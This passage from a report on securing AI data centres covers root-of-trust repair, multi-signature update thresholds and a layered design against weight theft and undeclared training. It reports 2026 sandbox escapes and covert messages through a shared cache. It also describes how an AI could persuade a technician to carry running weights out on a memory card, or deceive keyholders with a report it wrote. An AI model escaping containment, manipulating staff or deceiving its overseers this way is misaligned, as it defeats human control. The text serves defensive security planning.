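Some layers interfere with each other. Network taps have to read the traffic between accelerators, but confidential computing encrypts it. The owner would have to give the decryption key to a secured analysis computer, or turn off confidential computing during normal work and perhaps use it only for occasional tests on a small share of the chips. Better security at AI companies also makes it harder for foreign intelligence agencies to find out whether the companies are cheating.

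Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every difficulty they identify, but they expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The unsolved problems include:

- working out from the programs and data on a chip which numbers are the model's weights, even if the owner has disguised them;
- showing from the traffic between accelerators that a cluster did only the declared work;
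- building taps that can keep up, since traffic of 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds;
- building small computer clusters that both sides can guard, so that neither can steal the data or falsify the results.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, so governments could start with these while engineers work on the rest.

### Permanent or repairable

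If the first program on a chip can be changed, an attacker may be able to replace it with one that approves anything, but if it is permanent, nobody can correct its mistakes. Baker and colleagues give the example of Apple devices whose permanent start-up code had flaws that no update could remove. They also cite an Intel report that counts 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024, about one a week, in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and roots of trust. A designer who makes everything permanent has to assume that her product will be much better than these products.

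The usual compromise is to make only a very small part permanent, which checks signatures on everything else and keeps a version number that can only increase. Petrie and Aarne describe this counter as a protection against rollback, in which an attacker reinstalls an old, properly signed program that has a known flaw. The counter also prevents the owner from going back to the previous version after a bad update, so the manufacturer has to publish that version again under a higher number.

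Three methods of repair are available for the rest, and they deal with different faults.

**Several permitted algorithms.** Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm in a system already in use. The permanent code could contain two methods of checking signatures, one based on hashes and one on lattices, and require both to be valid. If an AI then broke the lattice method, the chip would remain secure even before anyone had heard about the attack. This is the fastest repair, but it protects only against a broken algorithm.

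If a chip can switch algorithms, an attacker could make it switch to the weaker one. A command to retire an algorithm should therefore require a valid signature made with the remaining algorithm and approval from several people. The chip should also make the retirement irreversible, for example by burning an internal fuse. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some training methods in reserve in case conditions change, and it is sensible to do the same with algorithms. A third, unused algorithm costs little to include at the factory and may be impossible to add later.

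**Approval by several parties.** Fixing mistakes in the changeable programs requires an update, and someone must decide who may sign it. Suppose five people hold keys, and each has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 5% chance of being unreachable or refusing to sign when a repair is urgent.

| Signatures required | Chance that corrupt holders can approve a bad update | Chance that missing holders block a good one |
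|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Three of five is a reasonable choice if both errors are equally bad. But these figures also assume that the keyholders fail independently. If all five keep their keys in the same type of device, one flaw in that device may expose every key. If all five rely on the same test report and an AI wrote it, one deception may be enough to get all five signatures. The keyholders should use devices from different manufacturers and arrange their own tests.

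Petrie and Aarne point out that an update can change the rules for later updates, including who may approve them. Three of the five approvers could use such an update to remove the other two. Changes to the list of approvers should therefore require more signatures than other updates. A minor change, such as adjusting a number within a range everyone has already accepted, could require fewer.

An update also has to reach the chip. If the chips only need to report what they are doing, the owner can install updates voluntarily, because each report includes the version of the rules. Chips that have to enforce a new rule need licences that require the latest version, and the owner can keep using a program with a known flaw until the current licence expires.

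A flaw in the permanent code or the circuits can be fixed only by replacing the hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing all 70,000 accelerators in the example would cost about $2.5 billion, and an owner who discovered the flaw halfway through the accelerators' useful life would lose about half of that. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA warned in December 2026 that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly replacement later.

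Replacement is much cheaper if the root of trust is on a separate card. At $500 a card, which is within the cost increase that Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept, 70,000 new cards would cost $35 million. A card is easier for an attacker to separate from its accelerator than a built-in circuit is, so it also needs a sealed case. A separate card is probably the better choice for equipment that has to last several years while AI searches for new attacks.

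### Which barriers failed in 2026

The incidents at OpenAI give some idea of which barriers fail first, and none of the reported causes was a broken cipher. A software failure caused the July sandbox escape, and a configuration failure caused the September one. The messages through a shared cache depended on permitted access, as did the flaws OpenAI later found in services with an outside connection.

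Anthropic's model defeated the mathematics of the signature scheme HAWK, but it did so in a deliberate test, before anyone relied on the scheme. The flaws it had found earlier in cryptographic libraries were software errors.

It would be a mistake to conclude from these events that an owner can neglect the mathematics and spend the money on configuration. An attacker uses the cheapest way out, and exploiting a wrong setting is cheaper than finding a new attack on a cipher. As owners close the easy exits, attackers have more reason to try the difficult ones, and the attack on HAWK showed that a mathematical attack can be cheap too. The list also includes only failures that somebody noticed.

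Permitted access should be examined first because it is often the common cause. A single outside connection exposes every program that answers on it, along with any undiscovered flaws in those programs. When OpenAI removed live internet access from the training of its most capable models, it guarded against many of these unknown flaws at once, which no number of software fixes could have done.

The July test also ran the models without their usual safety guardrails. This made sense because the test was meant to measure what the models could do, but it removed one layer during some of the riskiest work. An owner counting layers should include only those that will be switched on during the work.

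### A complete design for the data centre

We can now state all six claims about the 100 MW data centre. In this design it trains and tests models but doesn't serve customers, because the model could leak through the answers. The first two claims and the last are about an AI or a single employee, and the other three are about the owner.

| Claim | Layer | Assumption | Remaining gap | Sign of failure | Repair |
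|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 gigabytes leave in 30 days if nobody helps | One outgoing line at 30,000 bits per second, and a one-way link inward | Inspectors have found every other exit | Keys and short messages get out | An unknown transmitter or unexplained traffic | Cut the line and search the building again |
| No single employee can decrypt the stored model | 256-bit AES, with three of five officers needed for the key | The machine that combines the shares is clean | The model is readable in memory while it runs | A request for shares that nobody planned | Encrypt again with a new key |
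| If unapproved programs run on over 700 accelerators for over a day, inspectors have a 99% chance of finding out within a week | Signed reports, a sealed case for each accelerator and about 460 random checks a week | Running such programs means opening a case, and inspectors always notice | Smaller violations and hidden sites | A broken seal, a missing accelerator or a missing report | Remove the accelerator and revoke its key |
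| The owner cannot hide two training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year | A power meter, declared work and reruns of random samples | Inspectors know the chips' efficiency to within five percentage points | One such run | Electricity use that the declared work doesn't explain | Stop part of the site and examine its records |
| The accelerators stop within a week if the issuers refuse to renew | Weekly licences with three of five signatures | The case and its processor work as designed | A week of computing, or three persuaded issuers | A licence that an issuer doesn't remember signing | Let the licences expire and replace the keys |
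| No program can set the cooling outside safe limits | A small controller that checks every command | The limits are right | Anyone who can reach the wiring | A sudden rise in refused commands | Switch to manual control and correct the limits |

An owner could build the slow line, the divided key, the power accounts and the cooling controller with existing equipment. The licences would have to wait for a tested sealed system. Until then, the inspectors would have to rely on ordinary seals around whole racks and check about 360 racks each week instead of 460 individual accelerators. They should give little weight to signed reports from today's processors.

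If someone broke the signature algorithm, the reports and the licences would fail together. The line, the divided key, the power meter and the seals would still work, so the owner would lose only the fifth claim, although the third would then depend on the seals alone. Requiring two signature algorithms from the start would preserve the fifth claim too. A dishonest chip designer would cause much the same damage, even with two algorithms in place. A single dishonest key holder would not defeat any of the layers.

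The weakest point is a technician whom the AI has persuaded to help, because he could get past two of the layers that protect the weights. He could bypass the slow line by copying the running model from the computer's memory onto a memory card and carrying it out. The divided key would not stop him because the officers have already unlocked the model.

The owner can narrow this gap with accelerators that encrypt their memory, a rule that nobody enters the machine hall alone, and searches at the exit. A confidential phone line to someone outside the company would also help, because technicians could use it to report strange requests from an AI. None of these measures depends on a signature algorithm, and only the encrypted memory depends on the chip's designer.

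Before the data centre opens, the owner should run a harmless model on the machines, switch off the layers one at a time, and have a hired team attack what remains. The team should include someone who plays the helpful technician. The owner should repeat the exercise after every major update and whenever a more capable model is installed.
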